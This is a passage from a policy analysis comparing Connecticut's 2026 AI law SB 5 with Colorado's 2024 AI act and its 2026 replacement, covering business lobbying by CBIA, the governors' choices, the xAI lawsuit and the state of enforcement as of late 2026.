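In 2026 Maroney tried again with SB 5. It passed the Senate 32–4 on April 21 and the House 131–17 on May 1, and Lamont announced on June 2 that he had signed it. The law covers chatbots, social media for minors, whistleblowers at the largest AI developers, and workforce training. Its main rules for ordinary employers, which concern AI in employment decisions, apply from October 1, 2027.

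The law firm Holland & Knight concluded that these rules rely on disclosure and do not require risk assessments or impose internal governance duties, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The table compares the law with the two 2025 versions of SB 2.

| | SB 2, committee version (March 2025) | SB 2, Senate-passed (May 2025) | SB 5 (2026) |
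|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Every year | No | State agencies only |
| Risk management program | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, for employment |
| Reasons and appeal after a rejection | Yes | Yes | Not among the duties CBIA lists |
| Who enforces the decision rules | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

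The entry on reasons and appeals relies on CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026), a detailed breakdown of the bill for employers. CBIA had complained about human review so often that it is unlikely to have overlooked a duty to provide it.

An employer's notice must name the product, explain its purpose, and describe the kinds of personal data it analyzes, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. The Hartford employer with the scoring software would have to tell applicants all this before deciding, but would not have to test whether the scores disadvantaged older applicants. SB 5 still gives it some reason to test, because courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case.

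### What CBIA says it secured

In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), CBIA took credit for four limits on the employment rules: a clearer definition of the technology covered, narrower disclosure requirements, protection for trade secrets, and enforcement by the attorney general instead of private lawsuits.

Much of this was already in Maroney's earlier bills. Since 2023, he had planned for the attorney general to enforce the law. The Senate-passed SB 2 of 2025 protected trade secrets similarly and excluded routine tools such as spreadsheets and calculators. CBIA may have helped keep these limits in place, though that is a smaller achievement than winning new ones. It could still have taken some work, because the employment rules came partly from the legislature's labor committee, whose 2025 bill, SB 1484, would have let employees sue.

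CBIA also wrote that it had helped limit the whistleblower rules to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. CBIA's *AI, Data Privacy Bills Advance Despite Growing Concerns* (2026), published in March, already described the rules as limited to those developers. If CBIA did narrow the rules, it probably did so before the committee voted.

Employers did worse under SB 5 than they would have under SB 2 in one respect, the chance to fix violations. The 2025 committee version of SB 2 would have required the attorney general to let companies fix violations during the first year. SB 5 lets the attorney general decide whether to offer that chance, and the option ends after 2027, three months after the employment rules take effect.

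### What CBIA still opposed

CBIA opposed the employment sections to the end. It objected to the notices and to a clause under which using an automated tool is not a defense to a discrimination claim. It warned that the clause "expands liability exposure" for employers.

CBIA's position on SB 5 is hard to reconcile with the one it took a year earlier. In April 2025 it supported SB 1249's disclosure requirements and its clarification that AI cannot justify discrimination, which CBIA said was already the law. If that was right, repeating the point in SB 5 should have added little or no liability. CBIA had better grounds for changing its mind about disclosure, since SB 5's detailed notice takes work to prepare. Its 2026 articles on SB 5 do not explain either change.

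CBIA's voting scorecards suggest that neither bill was among its highest priorities. Each year CBIA rates legislators on bills it selects for their likely effect on jobs and the economy. *2025 State House Voting Records* (2025) covers 12 bills, not including SB 2. Some of those 12 also never reached the House floor, so the lack of a House vote does not explain why SB 2 was left out.

SB 5 is also missing from CBIA's *2026 State Senate Voting Records* (2026) and *2026 State House Voting Records* (2026). The only AI measure on them is SB 417, a study of grants to help small businesses adopt AI, which CBIA supported. The "SB 2" on the 2026 lists is an unrelated bill on energy taxes. SB 5 contained training programs that CBIA liked, but CBIA scored another mixed bill, HB 5003 on the workplace, as "opposed". CBIA may have left SB 5 out because it saw little use in marking down nearly every legislator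 in the state.

### Why Lamont signed this one

Governor Ned Lamont said in 2024 that one state should not act alone. When he signed SB 5, he said it was time for states to act because the federal government had not. In his office's announcement, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he spoke mainly about children and social media and said the law balanced protection with innovation.

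Maroney had added parts of two measures that Lamont backed, on the regulatory sandbox and on minors' use of social media and chatbots, so a veto would have blocked those provisions too. CT Mirror wrote that the additions seemed designed to win Lamont over, and its report on the House vote described a deal between the two men.

SB 5's rules for companies were also narrower. Its decision rules cover only employment, while the 2025 Senate-passed bill also covered credit, housing and education. A spokesperson for Lamont praised SB 5 for promoting safety "in specific use cases". The bargain and the narrower scope came at the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

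The argument about small firms had some effect in the legislature. Several House Republicans said that changes to the bill had met many of their concerns about small businesses, according to CT Mirror, which did not specify the changes. CBIA and Governor Lamont had both argued against a patchwork of state laws for two years, but Lamont signed a state law even though there was still no national standard. CBIA was still warning against "state-specific regulations" that May. With the governor on the other side, the law included employment rules despite CBIA's opposition.

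## The same dispute in Colorado

Colorado enacted a law much like SB 2 nine days after Connecticut's 2024 session ended. The Colorado House gave the bill preliminary approval on May 7, 2024, the same day Governor Lamont's veto threat stopped the Connecticut bill, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. The House passed it the next day, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat like Lamont, signed it on May 17. The law, Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), gave companies until February 1, 2026, to prepare, according to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

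CBIA called the two bills "nearly identical". They were alike because Maroney had worked out his framework with a bipartisan group of legislators from other states. Lamont said he would rather act with a consortium of states, but legislators had already formed something like one. If both bills had become law in 2024, a company selling hiring software would have had much the same duties in Connecticut and Colorado. This complicates the opponents' patchwork argument, although two states would not have amounted to a national standard.

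### How the two texts compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had the same core provisions as SB 2: a duty of reasonable care, risk management programs, impact assessments, notices, and, after an adverse decision, an explanation and a chance to appeal.

Colorado exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees on the same terms as the version of SB 2 that the Connecticut Senate passed in April 2024, so CBIA's complaint about fine-tuning applied there too. Firms that qualified did not need the risk management program, the impact assessments or the website statement, but they still had to use reasonable care, notify applicants and give them reasons for adverse decisions.

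Both bills left enforcement to the attorney general. Connecticut's gave companies 60 days to fix a violation. Colorado's had no such period, but a company had a defense if it found and fixed its own violation and followed a recognized risk framework. Connecticut's bill also counted sentencing and parole as consequential decisions, which Colorado's did not.

### Polis and Lamont

Colorado Governor Polis signed the state's AI law "with reservations", according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He warned that the law set up a complex compliance regime and risked a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation and competition. He wanted the legislature to refine it before it took effect. Connecticut Governor Lamont had threatened to veto SB 2 over much the same concerns.

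Their choices put pressure on different sides to reach a deal. In Connecticut, no law would pass unless the two sides agreed, so opponents could wait. In Colorado, SB 24-205 would take effect if there was no agreement, which gave business groups a reason to bargain and consumer groups a reason to hold out. But this advantage for consumer groups depended on the start date, which the legislature moved twice.

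### What each side argued

Colorado businesses made many of the same arguments as CBIA. *Colorado Act Legislation*, an account by the law firm Taft, describes fears that SB 24-205 would impose significant costs on companies with employees or customers in the state. Many people in the technology industry also said that companies would avoid doing business there. Governor Jared Polis himself made the argument against a patchwork of state laws.

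The two states differed more over small firms. CBIA's main request in 2025 was an exemption for them. Colorado had already exempted many small deployers from the most expensive duties, and the industry still pressed for changes. When the legislature replaced the law in 2026, the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group central to the negotiations, called the new version more workable for start-ups and small businesses, even though it has no small-business exemption. The Colorado group apparently cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which firms had to meet them.

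The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor and consumer groups, was on the other side. KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that its spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO labor federation, called the 2026 replacement "a good first step" and welcomed a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic state representative, voted for the replacement but said it did "nowhere near enough" about "black boxes" that decide who gets a job or a home. He wanted consumers to be able to sue, as EPIC and Consumer Reports had wanted in Connecticut.

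### Why Colorado rewrote the law before it started

Almost immediately after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to revisit the law. They cited concerns from the technology industry, according to KUNC. When Connecticut's committee held its hearing on the 2025 bill the following February, opponents could point to a state whose governor and sponsor wanted to change their law. Colorado's example was a fair warning about how long political support might last, but it wasn't evidence of how the law affected businesses, because none had yet had to comply.

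Business and consumer groups failed to agree on the promised revision during the 2025 regular session. That May, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and several members of Congress asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. A special session in August also produced no deal, but legislators agreed on a shorter delay. Senate Bill 25B-004, which Polis signed on August 28, moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reported.

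Polis then set up a working group with members from technology, business, labor and law. The group published a proposal on March 17, 2026, though even its members said the text needed more work, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. The legislature turned the proposal into Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 26-189), which passed in less than two weeks. Rodriguez said "everybody lost and everybody won." The Senate approved the final version 34–1 on May 12, after a 57–6 vote in the House, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

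Every change to Colorado's law came before any company had to comply, so experience of the law did not drive the changes. Lobbying is a plausible explanation, but too simple. The 2024 letter cited the industry's concerns, and a technology trade group was central to the talks. But Polis had doubts on the day he signed, and labor groups helped write the compromise.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and a European agreement in May 2026 to delay the EU's AI Act. The European agreement can't explain the working group's proposal, which the group had already published.

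On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block SB 24-205, and on April 24 the federal government joined on its side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). xAI argued that the law violated free speech and burdened interstate commerce, among other claims. The federal government argued that the duty to watch for unequal results was itself discriminatory because it pushed companies to adjust their systems by race and sex. The suit came too late to have started the rewrite, but it may have hurried the legislature. Rodriguez's bill appeared on May 1, four days after the court paused enforcement.

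### What the 2026 law repealed and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them with narrower ones. It drops the term "high-risk" AI and covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
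| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Every year | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction, appeal | Explanation of the software's role, correction, human review |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

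A Denver employer that uses the same scoring software as the Hartford employer must tell applicants so, which it can do with a notice beside the application form. If it rejects 400 people, it has 30 days to send each of them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. It must also explain how to ask for more information, correct wrong data and request a review. It must keep records for three years, but it does not have to test whether the scores disadvantage older applicants.

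Colorado's right to human review goes further than the one CBIA opposed in Connecticut in 2025. Applicants can ask for a review even if their data were correct. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the result, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than just accept the score. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse many small firms or very few, depending on how the attorney general applies the phrase.

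On other points, the act meets objections that CBIA had raised. It excludes advertising, routine scheduling, and tools that only organize information for a person to read, so most of the everyday hiring software on CBIA's list would fall outside it. Under existing discrimination law, an employer and a developer are each liable for their own share of the fault. The act helps small firms in their dealings with vendors by voiding contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This is the accountability for developers that Forseth welcomed.

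Colorado and Connecticut ended up with similar laws. Both abandoned the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies, and both kept disclosure requirements and enforcement by the attorney general. Colorado kept broader rules, which cover employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and some government services, though many health care organizations and insurers have exemptions. The decision rules in Connecticut's SB 5 cover only employment.

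### What is in force now

As of early December 2026, Colorado is not enforcing either law. The new law's duties apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Its effective-date clause appears to postpone the repeal of the 2024 law to that day too, which would mean the 2024 duties formally began on June 30, 2026. But lawyers have generally described the old law as repealed before it took effect, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* does.

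The point has made little practical difference because of the xAI case. On April 27, with the state's agreement, a federal magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing SB 24-205 or any replacement passed that session. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket showed no such motion by November 16. Companies will have duties from January 1, but the attorney general may not be able to seek penalties, which can reach $20,000 per violation, until well into 2027.

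Weiser's office must adopt the rules by January 1. It filed a first draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and both sides were still seeking changes when it held a hearing on October 26. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Technology, banking and other business groups still had objections after the impact assessments were dropped. They complained of possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported.

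The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. EPIC had warned Connecticut that attorneys general might lack the staff to enforce such rules, and this budget makes the warning look reasonable.

### Whether companies left, and what compliance cost

CBIA predicted that regulation would drive AI companies and investment away. In Colorado, the best-documented evidence for this is that people in the industry feared it would happen. Taft reports the concern but doesn't say how many companies left or stayed away, and KUNC's history of the two-year fight doesn't name any that did.

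Even a good count would be hard to interpret. A law can influence investment before it takes effect, because founders choose locations years ahead. If AI firms had stopped opening offices in Denver after May 2024 while continuing to open them in comparable cities, that would support CBIA's argument. But within weeks of signing the law, the state's leaders promised to change it, so companies might have waited to see the final version. A lack of departures would therefore not prove that the original rules were harmless.

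As in Connecticut, the duties apply to any company that sells in the state, wherever it is based, so the number of companies that leave is the wrong measure of the law's effect. A better test would compare the products and prices that vendors offer Colorado employers before and after enforcement begins.

The delay makes compliance costs even harder to judge. Some companies probably spent money preparing for SB 24-205, but no regulator ever made them carry out its yearly assessments. The benefits are just as uncertain, because nobody knows whether those assessments would have caught discriminatory software. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Weiser's department had provided no quantitative analysis of what its rules for the replacement law would cost businesses. He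 asked the department to publish one and to give companies at least a year after the final rules to comply.

The prediction of a patchwork of differing state laws has proved the most accurate. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) shows that the two differ widely. California's apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, and only to companies above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's apply to organizations of any size whenever software materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final call. An employer whose managers carefully review every score the software produces may therefore be exempt from California's rules but covered by Colorado's. Connecticut's employment rules take effect later, on October 1, 2027.
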